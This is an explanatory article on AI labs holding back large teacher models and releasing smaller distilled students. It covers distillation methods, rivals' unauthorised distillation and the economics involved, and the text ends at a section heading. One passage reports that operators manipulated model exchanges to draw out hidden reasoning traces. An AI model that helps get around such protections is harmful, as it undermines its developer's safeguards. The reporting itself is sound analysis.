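# Large teacher models held back while smaller distilled models are released

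## What does it mean to hold back a teacher and release its student?

A company that develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can keep its strongest model in-house, use it to train a smaller one, and sell access to the smaller one. The large model is the withheld teacher, and the smaller one is the released student. This arrangement matters to competitors as well as customers, because AI companies sometimes train their own models on text from one another's products. A rival that trains on the student's text learns from the teacher only indirectly, and it is unclear how much of the teacher's ability reaches the rival's model.

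### How a language model gets its abilities

A language model works on *tokens*, chunks of text that are usually a word or a piece of one. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary, which often has a hundred thousand or more, will come next. Software produces a chatbot's reply by repeatedly picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. The full list of probabilities at each step, called the model's *output probabilities*, holds much more information than the one token the software picks.

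The probabilities depend on the model's *parameters*, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. A model often has hundreds of billions of them. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. The number of these *active parameters* largely determines how much computation it takes to run the model, so even a very large model can need fairly little.

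Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the developer runs the model on an enormous body of writing and code and repeatedly adjusts its parameters to raise the probability it gives to the actual next token. The usual measure of this stage is pretraining loss, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes as how well the raw model compresses the information in text.

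A raw model can continue any text but is a poor assistant. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer collects example answers and trains the model further to reproduce them. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks such as solving a maths problem or fixing a bug in a program, a checker or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to good scores. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. Many recent models also write a *reasoning trace* before they answer, in which they restate the question, try different approaches, check intermediate results and drop the approaches that fail.

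### Distillation

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher. *KDFP* (2026), a technical paper on the method, traces it to work by Bucilua and colleagues in 2006, who used large models to generate artificial data and trained a smaller classifier on it. The better-known version came in 2015 from three Google researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Oriol Vinyals. They wanted to compress an ensemble, many models running side by side, into a single model that was cheaper to run, and they saw that ordinary training discarded information. In Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*, Vinyals recalls that training at the time penalised confusing a dog with a fox as much as confusing it with a pizza.

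The teacher's probabilities supply information that a bare label leaves out. In an example from Quanta Magazine, a teacher assigns a picture a 30% chance of showing a dog, 20% a cat, 5% a cow and 0.5% a car. From these numbers the student can learn that dogs look quite like cats, a little like cows and hardly at all like cars, which it couldn't learn from the label "dog" alone. A language model produces a similar list for every token it writes, with a hundred thousand entries instead of four.

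People disagree about what counts as distillation. Quanta Magazine uses the word only when whoever trains the student has access to the teacher's internals. In that sense, nobody can secretly distill a closed model, because an outsider can only ask it questions and train on the answers. The companies concerned use the word more loosely. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one, with or without the consent of the stronger model's owner.

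The loose sense of distillation is more useful for following ability from company to company, as long as we keep track of how much access each developer had to the teacher. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes white-box distillation, which assumes access to the teacher's internal representations or token-level probabilities, from black-box distillation, which uses only the teacher's text. According to *SODA* (2026), which proposes an alternative, the standard black-box method is supervised fine-tuning on answers that the teacher wrote. So outsiders who distill a model are mostly using an ordinary training method on examples written by somebody else's model.

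The teacher also doesn't have to be larger than the student, although the 2025 text of *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, a state bill on advanced AI, defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. Much current practice falls outside that definition. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a survey of developers' technical reports, describes a newer use in which a lab makes several copies of one base model, trains each further in a single field such as maths or coding, and distills all of them into one student of the same size. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten such specialist teachers. A lab may never offer these specialists to anyone, which literally makes them withheld teachers, but it creates them to get their skills into the product. A lab's use of distillation is therefore not,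 on its own, evidence that it has a larger and stronger model in reserve.

### The three-model chain and who sees what

The case of interest involves three models. A lab trains a large teacher and keeps it private, then uses it to help train a student that it offers to the public. A competitor collects text from the student and trains a rival model on it, along with much other data. This last step is *second-generation distillation*, which means distillation from a model that was itself distilled.

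The lab has full access to the first two models. It holds the teacher's weights, can record the full output probabilities at every token, and can read every reasoning trace in full. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI safety industry body, lists a teacher's probability distribution and hidden states (the intermediate results of its calculation) among what a company can use when distilling its own models. The lab can also have the student write while the teacher scores each token, which is called on-policy distillation. All this takes computing time, but no outside party limits how often the lab may query its own teacher.

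The rival sees nothing of the teacher whatever. From the student it gets text, and the text is less complete than it looks.

Output probabilities are the first thing missing. OpenAI once returned some of them. Its *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a setting that gave the probabilities of up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. The cap later rose to 20, still a small fraction of the full list. One user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, wrote that the company had not offered the feature for any of its reasoning models since the first, o1-preview. A forum post is weak evidence, but it is consistent with *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which says that most frontier models do not expose these probabilities and gives this as the practical reason for black-box distillation.

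The reasoning trace is missing too. Developers who pay for Claude get at most a summary of its reasoning, written by a different model, and no setting returns the raw text, according to Anthropic's guide *Thinking*. On the newest models, even the summary is off unless the developer asks for it. Customers do receive the full trace in encrypted form, so that their software can send it back with the next request. OpenAI also withholds raw reasoning and offers a summary. Customers still pay for the hidden reasoning, which makes up 1,024 of the 1,186 billed tokens, or about 86%, in a sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*.

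That leaves the rival with answers, perhaps summaries, and whatever else it can get the student to write through clever prompting. This is still a lot. The rival can use the answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. It can also ask the student to grade other models' work and use the grades as scores for reinforcement learning, or ask it for new exercises. Anthropic reports seeing all of these in traffic it attributes to competing labs.

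The protection around the reasoning trace is also imperfect. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes operators who manipulated their exchanges with the models to draw out protected reasoning, without breaking encryption or entering a database. There is no such protection when the lab publishes the student's weights for anyone to download, as Google does with its Gemma models. A rival can then see every probability the student computes, but this white-box access to the student gives it no more access to the teacher than before.

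Some licences allow a rival to train on a model's outputs, but many companies' terms of use forbid it. Anthropic calls the forbidden kind "distillation attacks", while OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum call it "adversarial distillation". *Unauthorised distillation* is a plainer name for training on another company's outputs against its terms of use, and it leaves open how much harm is done.

### Arrangements that look similar

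Three other ways of selling models resemble this one from outside, and people who discuss withheld teachers easily run them together.

A company may sell one model under two levels of safeguards. The public version refuses certain requests, for example on hacking or dangerous biology, and approved customers get a version that answers more of them. Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are such a pair. The company is withholding permission to use an ability, not a stronger set of weights, and neither version was distilled from the other. On any subject the safeguards don't restrict, such as ordinary coding or mathematics, a rival that queries the public version is therefore querying the full model, not a distilled copy that may have lost some ability.

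A company may also sell a small model beside the large model that taught it. The Chinese company DeepSeek did something close to this with its reasoning model, R1. It fine-tuned compact models on R1's reasoning traces, as Hugging Face recounts, and R1 itself was also open to the public. In this arrangement the small models are still students, but the teacher is not withheld, and a rival that wants its ability can pay the higher price to use it. General statements about industry practice mostly fit this arrangement at least as well as one in which the teacher is withheld. Anthropic writes that frontier labs "routinely distill their own models" to make cheaper versions for customers, which is good evidence that labs use distillation but doesn't show whether they also sell the larger models. Product lists are even less informative. In mid-2026 OpenAI was pointing developers to GPT-5.5 for most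 work, GPT-5.5 Pro for the hardest problems and GPT-5.4 mini for low cost, but such a list doesn't show which model, if any, taught another.

A lab may also release the teacher later than the student, because it finished the student first or needs some months to test the large model and find enough chips to serve it. During those months the teacher is held back, since outsiders can query only the student, and the situation looks the same as permanent withholding. Claims that a teacher is withheld therefore need dates. A lab that never releases its teacher could keep part of the model's ability from rivals indefinitely, whereas a delayed release gives the lab a head start only until the release date.

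These exclusions leave a fairly narrow definition. A held-back teacher is a model that is stronger than anything its owner sells, that helped train what the owner does sell, and that outsiders cannot query at the time in question.

### Two questions, and a way to measure the second

The subject raises two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether leading labs really hold back large teacher models and release smaller models distilled from them. The evidence for this consists of technical reports, statements by people in a position to know, guesses based on prices and speeds, and a fair amount of rumour. The second is how much of the teacher's ability a rival can obtain with access only to the student. Researchers can study this by experimenting on models whose weights they have, and their results would still apply even if no lab had ever held back a teacher.

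The second question needs a unit. A convenient one is the *gap recovered*, which compares what a learner gained with what it stood to gain:

gap recovered = (learner's score after training − learner's score before) ÷ (source's score − learner's score before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a withheld teacher scores 80 on some test, and that its student scores 74 with the teacher's help but would have scored 50 without it. The student has recovered 24 points of the 30-point gap, or 80%. A rival model that starts at 44 then trains on the student's answers and reaches 62. Its 18-point gain recovers 60% of its original 30-point gap to the student, and 50% of its 36-point gap to the teacher, which it never had access to.

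The last figure is the relevant one for withheld teachers. Multiplying the other two gives it exactly only when the student and the rival start from the same score. Here they started from different scores, so multiplying gives 48% (80% of 60%) instead of 50%.

The measure is unstable when the source is barely better than the learner. If they score 80 and 78, a one-point fluke moves the result by 50 percentage points. The figure exceeds 100% if the learner outscores its source. The result applies to only one test and may be quite different on another. It also doesn't show what caused the gain. A rival trains on many things at once, and some of the 18 points might have come without the student's answers, so a careful experiment also trains a copy of the rival without them.

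A more basic obstacle is that the formula requires the teacher's score, 80 in this example, and only the owner of a withheld teacher can run the test. Outsiders can apply the measure to a real case only if the lab has published the teacher's scores, or at least admitted that the teacher exists.

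## Which labs are known to have done it?

Meta is the only leading developer known to have named a stronger, unreleased model as the teacher of models it released. The other well-known case, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus, rests on a claim by an outside research firm, and Anthropic's chief executive has denied at least part of that claim. Other cases are mostly guesses based on price, speed and size. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that they have models beyond the ones they sell, but neither is known to have said that it uses those models as teachers for the ones it sells.

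### Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth

On April 5, 2025, Meta published the weights of Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. It also described a third model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which it was holding back for the time being. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta called Behemoth its most powerful model yet and a teacher for the new models.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
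| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | weights free to download |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | weights free to download |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 288 billion | nearly 2 trillion | still in training |

Behemoth uses about 17 times as many parameters per token as either of the smaller models, Maverick and Scout. Meta distilled Maverick from Behemoth during pretraining and credited this with "substantial quality improvements" in Maverick's test results. The extent of Behemoth's role in training Scout is less clear. Meta credits distillation from Behemoth for both models in its opening summary, but describes the process only for Maverick in the technical passage.

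Meta's account is among the strongest evidence available on the subject, because Meta trained the models itself, named Behemoth as the teacher and gave its size. It also published some of the teacher's scores, reporting that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several maths and science tests. However, Meta chose those tests and had an interest in making an unfinished model look good.

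Meta wrote that it was "not yet releasing" Behemoth because training was still under way, but it never released the model. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had planned to launch it in April, then moved the date to June, and then to the autumn or later, as its engineers struggled to improve it enough. In July The New York Times reported that Meta had finished the training but put off the release because the model did poorly in internal tests, and that work on it stopped after the company set up a new "superintelligence" lab.

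Behemoth therefore fits the definition of a withheld teacher, but the press reports suggest that Meta held it back because it was disappointing. Secrecy would be a strange explanation, because a company that wanted to keep a teacher's ability from competitors would have little reason to let them download the student.

### Google and OpenAI

Google has written openly about distillation for years, and in at least one case it sold both the teacher and the distilled model. According to its 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5, it distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

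Google's later reports are vaguer. They confirm that it used distillation, but not that it withheld the teacher. Google said it distilled Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Gemini 2.5 models, but didn't name the teacher. The obvious candidate is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also on sale, but a bigger model that Google never sold would fit the description equally well. Google also used distillation for every model in Gemma 3, a family of small models with downloadable weights. It trained them on a teacher's output probabilities, sampling 256 at each token, and used a large teacher again in the later stages of training, but didn't say which model or models it used as teachers.

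OpenAI's GPT-4.5 attracted similar suspicions. OpenAI released it in February 2025, described it as very large and expensive to run, and charged developers $150 per million output tokens. Less than two months later, it announced that it would withdraw the model from its developer service in July, which made it easy to imagine that OpenAI had kept it in-house to teach cheaper models. At the launch, however, OpenAI described only the reverse, saying that it had developed ways to train larger models on data derived from smaller ones.

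OpenAI has also said that it used one of its models to help train another. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said that the company had used o3, a reasoning model released that April, to write teaching material for GPT-5. However, o3 was the older model and was already on sale. A rival that wanted to learn from it could have paid to query it, subject to OpenAI's terms and with the raw reasoning hidden.

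GPT-4.5 shows that a model can be released and later withdrawn. After July 2025, developers could no longer query it through the ordinary service, though a rival might have saved earlier answers. OpenAI has not publicly said that it used GPT-4.5 as a teacher after that date.

### Claude 3.5 Opus

Anthropic has traditionally sold small, medium and large versions of Claude, called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. In June 2024 it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and said that a Haiku and an Opus of the same generation would follow later that year. In October it released an improved Sonnet under the same name, which users nicknamed Claude 3.6. Claude 3.5 Haiku also came out, but Claude 3.5 Opus never did. Lee (2024), in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, described a wider pattern that year, in which leading labs released smaller models that performed surprisingly well, but no bigger models that were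 dramatically better than earlier ones.

On December 11, 2024, Patel, Nishball and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in *Scaling Laws* that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that it performed well, but that Anthropic had decided not to release it. Instead, they wrote, Anthropic improved Sonnet by using Opus to generate synthetic data (training examples written by a model) and to help with reward modelling, which supplies the scores for reinforcement learning. Data from users also contributed. They attributed the decision to cost, because the improved Sonnet was much better than before and hardly more expensive to run.

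Patel and colleagues said that this was how Anthropic got the "new Claude 3.5 Sonnet", the October version. They named no source, so a reader has to judge the claim by the record of Patel's firm and by how well the claim fits other facts.

Seven weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seemed to contradict this claim in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay mainly about Chinese competition that Simon Willison dates to January 29, 2025. Amodei called Claude 3.5 Sonnet a mid-sized model that had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He added that it "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model", and that this was "contrary to some rumors".

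Amodei's denial is broad enough to include a larger model writing training examples or scoring answers, not only distillation from output probabilities. If it covers the October version, SemiAnalysis was wrong.

But the essay's dates point to the June version. Amodei wrote that Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months earlier, which means between late January and late April 2024. Any training that turned the June model into the October one presumably took place between the two releases, about three to seven months before the essay. He also wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, and that again gives June 2024. Taken literally, Amodei denied that a larger model helped to train the June version, but his denial may not cover the October one, so he and SemiAnalysis could both be right if its claim is applied to October.

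There are good reasons to read the denial more broadly, though. Amodei was answering rumours, and the most prominent one concerned the October version of Sonnet. He also wrote that Sonnet "remains notably ahead" of DeepSeek's new model in many tests, and the current Claude 3.5 Sonnet in January 2025 was the October version. Unless he chose his words with great care, it would be odd to mention a rumour and then deny something slightly different. The Decoder, in *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, understood him to be denying that Sonnet had learned from synthetic data made by unreleased models such as Opus 3.5. An ordinary reader would take it the same way, but The Decoder was interpreting the same essay and had no separate confirmation.

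Amodei did acknowledge in general terms that AI companies train larger models they don't release. He wrote that they use some of their extra chips to train models that are "not yet ready" or that needed more than one attempt. If Claude 3.5 Opus was one of these, his remark conflicts with SemiAnalysis's account that training went well, and it suggests the model wasn't released because it wasn't ready or needed another attempt.

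Almost two years later, on December 4, 2026, Kaplan published charts of the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models since 2023, in reply to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. The charts also give each model's score on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the charts, lists the same loss, 0.279, for the June 2024 Sonnet, the October 2024 Sonnet and the Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025. Their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

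The identical losses suggest that Anthropic didn't build the October model on a better raw model, but improved it afterwards through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis said Opus had helped at this stage, so the losses are consistent with its account, but they fit ordinary reinforcement learning just as well. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern on a larger scale. According to 机器之心, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss and o3's is only slightly lower, yet the three score 127, 142.5 and 149 on the AECI. Reinforcement learning can produce gains of this size, so it could explain Sonnet's 2.9-point gain without a hidden teacher.

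That gain also looks small for a model that SemiAnalysis described as significantly improved. But a model can improve a lot in one field without raising its score on a broad index much. Anthropic reported that the upgrade raised Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 33% to 49%. Better training on programming tasks could have produced that improvement with or without Opus.

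The case remains unresolved. A detailed report cites no named source, and someone who would know has denied it, but it is unclear whether the denial covers the October model. Anthropic could settle the question with a brief statement about that model.

### Guesses from size and price

Companies usually keep their models' sizes secret, but outsiders can estimate them from how fast the models write and what the companies charge. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, December 2024), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, uses this method to estimate that GPT-4o has around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, compared with 1.8 trillion for the original GPT-4. Both newer models generally did better than GPT-4.

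The estimate for GPT-4o starts from a comparison of OpenAI's own products.

| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 55 at most | $30 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 100 to 150 | $10 |

A model that is both faster and cheaper is probably smaller, because the chips have fewer parameters to process for each token. Erdil used a theoretical model of serving costs, assuming that an Nvidia H200 chip costs $3 an hour, and found that GPT-4 would have to be roughly an eighth of its size to reach GPT-4o's speed at a plausible price. That gave an estimate of 200 billion parameters, which he warned could easily be off by a factor of two.

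The figure for Sonnet is less certain. Sonnet generated about 60 tokens per second and cost $15 per million tokens. By Erdil's calculation, a very efficient setup might have served even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. His lower figure depends on assuming that Anthropic charges well above cost. He also considered that Sonnet hardly slowed down on very long inputs.

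Erdil thought that both GPT-4o and Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models. It was only one of several explanations he gave for the shrinkage, and the others need no teacher:

- When a model has hundreds of millions of users, running it costs more than training it. It then makes sense to train a small model for longer than would otherwise be efficient, and save money on every answer.
- In 2022 researchers at DeepMind published the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which showed that labs had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Labs then shifted spending from size to text.
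- Reasoning models write many tokens before they answer, so cheap and fast tokens became more valuable.
- Labs were spending more on generating synthetic data, which lets them put more computing into training without making the model any bigger.

The last of these can involve a larger teacher, but a model can also learn from its own successful attempts. Even if distillation did explain the small sizes, the teacher could have been a released model. OpenAI could have used GPT-4, which was larger than GPT-4o and already on sale. Anthropic had likewise released Claude 3 Opus before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Amodei's denial would rule out Opus as the teacher too, at least for the June version of Sonnet.

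Erdil expected models to stop shrinking. He thought there was an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and he listed Claude 3.5 Opus as a possible example. He published this two days after SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had decided not to release Opus.

### Training compute in 2026

The amount of computing used in training is a similar clue. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including some that were the most capable available at the time. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he attributed this to rapid progress in the algorithms that turn computing into ability. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 operations as a threshold for regulating the most advanced models.

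The disclosure doesn't favor a hidden teacher over Kaplan's explanation of these figures, although a model distilled from a far more expensive one could also reach the frontier on a modest budget. The disclosure covers only "most" of the models, and the exceptions could include the largest ones.

Training-compute totals may also leave out the computing used for a teacher model. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether they include the computing another model uses to write training examples. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan listed synthetic data, experiments and reinforcement learning among the reasons computing remains important, even though the total for a single training run has become a poor guide to ability. A student's total could therefore be low partly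 because the lab had already used a lot of computing on its teacher.

In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov, who has published many estimates of model sizes and training costs, suggested two ways Anthropic might have got from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8. It might have trained the same model on much more text, or continued the pretraining by distilling from the raw model behind Claude Mythos 5, a larger system. Nesov offered the distillation explanation as a guess, in half a sentence, and cited no statement from Anthropic. If the guess is right, Anthropic withheld the teacher only briefly. Opus 4.8 was already on sale when Anthropic released Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, in June 2026.

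### Mythos, Fable and the unreleased models of 2026

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different levels of safeguards, so neither was distilled from the other. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at the same price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Fable has separate safety systems that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, as well as distillation attempts, and route them to the weaker Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such switch, and in those sessions Fable performed essentially the same as Mythos 5.

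Their predecessor was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave in April 2026 only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and run critical software. For about two months, ordinary customers couldn't use it or anything as strong from Anthropic. Anthropic then released Fable 5, which had the same ability or slightly more, at less than half the price. Fable 5 could be a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention distillation between the two. The lower price could also reflect a cheaper way to run the same model or a smaller profit margin. 机器之心 lists the same pretraining loss for both, 0.250, which would also make sense if Anthropic had trained the same raw model further.

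By late 2026, outsiders could tell whether the labs were holding back better models. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, and 机器之心 lists their loss (lower is better) and AECI scores (higher is better) alongside those of the released models.

| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, released | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, released | 0.237 | 179.4 |
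| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The November model is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic sells. That gap is larger than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Kaplan confirmed that the November model is the most capable model in use inside the company.

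The August model is probably not a withheld teacher. Its loss is almost the same as Fable 5.2's and its AECI score is lower, so it may be an early, partly trained version of Fable 5.2. The September model is a stronger candidate because it outscores Fable 5.2. If it was ready before Fable 5.2 finished training, Anthropic could have used it to write training examples for Fable 5.2 or grade its answers, but the charts don't show whether Anthropic did.

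OpenAI has revealed less about its own unreleased model. Pachocki (2026) published the company's pretraining results on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on text from OpenAI's own codebase. The data include an internal model, whose loss 机器之心 gives as 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model OpenAI sells. These numbers can't be compared with Anthropic's because the two companies measure loss on different text.

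A lower loss usually means a better raw model, but not necessarily a more capable finished one. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on the AECI to o3's 149. 机器之心 treats Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal models as clearly stronger than their public products. A direct measure of ability supports that judgement for Anthropic, but the only published evidence for OpenAI's internal model is its loss, and Anthropic has no AECI score for it.

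None of these disclosures identifies an unreleased model as the teacher of a released one. The labs have probably used their best models this way at some point, since they already have them running and need large amounts of training data. According to 机器之心, Amodei suggested a cooling-off period of some days between the end of a frontier model's training and its first use in research on AI capabilities. This suggests that labs otherwise start using new models almost immediately, since the rule would make little difference if they didn't. But "research" could just as easily mean writing code and running experiments as teaching another model. Both companies have promised to admit independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, who could test unreleased models directly and ask which models were used to teach others.

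## Why would a lab release the student instead of the teacher?

A lab that has paid to train a strong model has a reason to sell it. When it sells only a smaller student, people usually say that the teacher is too expensive to run, that the lab fears rivals would copy it, or that letting outsiders use it would be dangerous. The evidence is strongest for cost. The copying explanation comes mainly from commentators, and no lab appears to have said publicly that it withheld a teacher for this reason. Safety is a better explanation for some of the 2026 restrictions than for the earlier cases.

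Demand for cheap models can't by itself explain why a lab never sells a teacher, because a lab can sell both teacher and student. In testimony to the US Senate, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) explained that major AI companies routinely distill their most advanced models because smaller ones are cheaper to run and easier to use. Her example was Google's Gemini Flash series, but Google also sold Gemini 1.5 Pro, the teacher of Gemini 1.5 Flash.

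### What it costs to run the teacher

By a rough calculation from Meta's published figures, Llama 4 Behemoth, the teacher, takes about 17 times as much computation as Maverick, the student, to produce the same amount of text. Running a language model takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters and Maverick has 17 billion, so Behemoth takes about 576 billion operations per token and Maverick about 34 billion.

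The lab has to weigh this saving against the cost of distillation. To train Maverick on Behemoth's output probabilities, Meta had to run Behemoth over Maverick's training text, which Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) puts at about 22 trillion tokens. Maverick's own training took about six operations per active parameter for each token, because training involves working out how to adjust the parameters as well as running the model.

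| Item | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Running the teacher over the training text | 2 × 288 billion × 22 trillion | 1.27 × 10^25 |
| Training the student | 6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion | 0.22 × 10^25 |
| Saving on each token served | 2 × (288 billion − 17 billion) | 5.42 × 10^11 |

The first two rows add up to 1.49 × 10^25 operations. Dividing this by the saving per token gives a break-even point of about 27.5 trillion tokens. If 300 million people each used 1,000 tokens a day (invented numbers), a lab would reach that point in about three months, and every token after that would be a net saving in compute compared with serving the teacher.

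Most of the cost is the teacher's share, which has a simple break-even formula of its own:

break-even tokens = tokens the teacher processes × teacher's cost per token ÷ (teacher's cost per token − student's cost per token)

For Behemoth and Maverick, this comes to 22 trillion × 288 ÷ 271, or about 23.4 trillion tokens. The result depends little on how much bigger the teacher is. If the teacher cost only five times as much to run as the student, the multiplier on the 22 trillion would be 1.25 instead of 1.06. A lab with a much larger teacher therefore recovers the teacher's share of the cost once the student has served roughly as many tokens as the teacher processed.

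Meta used less compute than the table suggests. It trained Maverick on probabilities that Behemoth computed during its own training, a method called *codistillation*. According to Meta, quoted in Capacity Media's *Meet Meta's Llama 4*, this covered most of Maverick's training data, and Meta ran Behemoth separately only for data it added later. If the added data made up less than half of the total, the break-even point falls below 16 trillion tokens.

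The calculation leaves out the cost of training Behemoth. Lockwood's *Llama 4* reports that Behemoth was trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, which implies at least 5.2 × 10^25 operations, about 23 times as many as Maverick's training took. A lab choosing which of two finished models to sell can ignore this cost because it has already spent the money, but a lab deciding whether to build a teacher has to count it, and would want to spread it over several students or other uses inside the company.

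The number of operations is only a rough guide to the cost of running a model. Chips must hold all of a model's parameters in memory, and Behemoth has only about five times as many parameters as Maverick. Meta also gave Maverick's weights away, so much of the saving went to whoever ran the model.

Distillation is usually cheaper still when it happens after pretraining. Patel and colleagues described this kind in their disputed account of Claude 3.5 Opus, in which the teacher wrote training examples and helped score answers. They note that a lab may generate many solutions to a programming problem and keep only those that pass the tests, which wastes a lot of computing. Even so, if Opus wrote a trillion tokens and cost five times as much to run as Sonnet (the ratio of Claude 3 Opus's price to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's), Anthropic would have recovered the expense after Sonnet had served 1.25 trillion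 tokens in place of Opus.

Patel and colleagues' case for keeping Opus private assumes that the improved Sonnet was good enough to leave few customers wanting the larger model.

### Why not charge more?

Lee doubted that cost fully explained why labs held back their large models. He argued that if Anthropic or OpenAI had a dramatically better large model, they would sell it at whatever price made it profitable. OpenAI had just started charging $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro, which included the most powerful version of its o1 model, so it evidently believed that some customers would pay a lot for better answers. Lee concluded that the unreleased models probably weren't that impressive.

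Bloomberg's reporting from November 2024 fits this explanation. According to a passage quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything*, Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Opus beat the older version in tests, but by less than it should have, given its size and cost. This conflicts less than it seems to with Patel and colleagues' claim that the model performed well, because a lab's best model yet may still not be enough better to justify five times the price.

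OpenAI tried charging more with GPT-4.5, which it released on February 27, 2025 at prices far above those of its other models. The table combines prices that Willison (2025) collected that day in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* with those of GPT-4.1, which came out in April.

| Model | Dollars per million input tokens | Dollars per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 75 | 150 |
| o1 | 15 | 60 |
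| GPT-4o | 2.50 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 8 |

OpenAI questioned from the start whether it would keep GPT-4.5 in its API, the service through which developers' software queries a model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's expensive GPT-4.5 might vanish from the API, leaving developers in limbo*. On April 14 it gave developers three months' notice. It withdrew the model on July 14 and recommended GPT-4.1 instead, at less than a fifteenth of the price.

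Some developers still wanted the larger model. In *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user wrote that GPT-4.1 was far behind GPT-4.5 in their own tests, while another was reluctant to use GPT-4.5 because of the cost. These are only two comments, but they illustrate why a very large model is hard to sell, since fewer people will pay 19 times as much for output than will notice the difference in quality.

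A shortage of chips raises the required price further. If a lab's chips are already fully used, generating one token with a teacher like Behemoth means generating about 17 fewer tokens with a student like Maverick. The lab would then want about 17 times the student's price per token, even if much less would cover the teacher's electricity and hardware costs. Lee's argument is therefore strongest when a lab has spare computing capacity.

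The lab may also have better uses for the teacher than selling it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to grow for this reason. Before a release, a company has to build safeguards and user interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model in skills such as designing slides, which its own AI researchers hardly need. This work takes effort away from building the next model. He thinks leading labs will increasingly decide it isn't worthwhile, because they expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more access today.

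Labs might also hold back their best models for commercial reasons. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, from July 2026, suggests that labs could keep these models for their own software products, leaving competing software companies with weaker ones. However, this would probably destroy much of what the labs earn from their APIs.

### Keeping the teacher's answers from rivals

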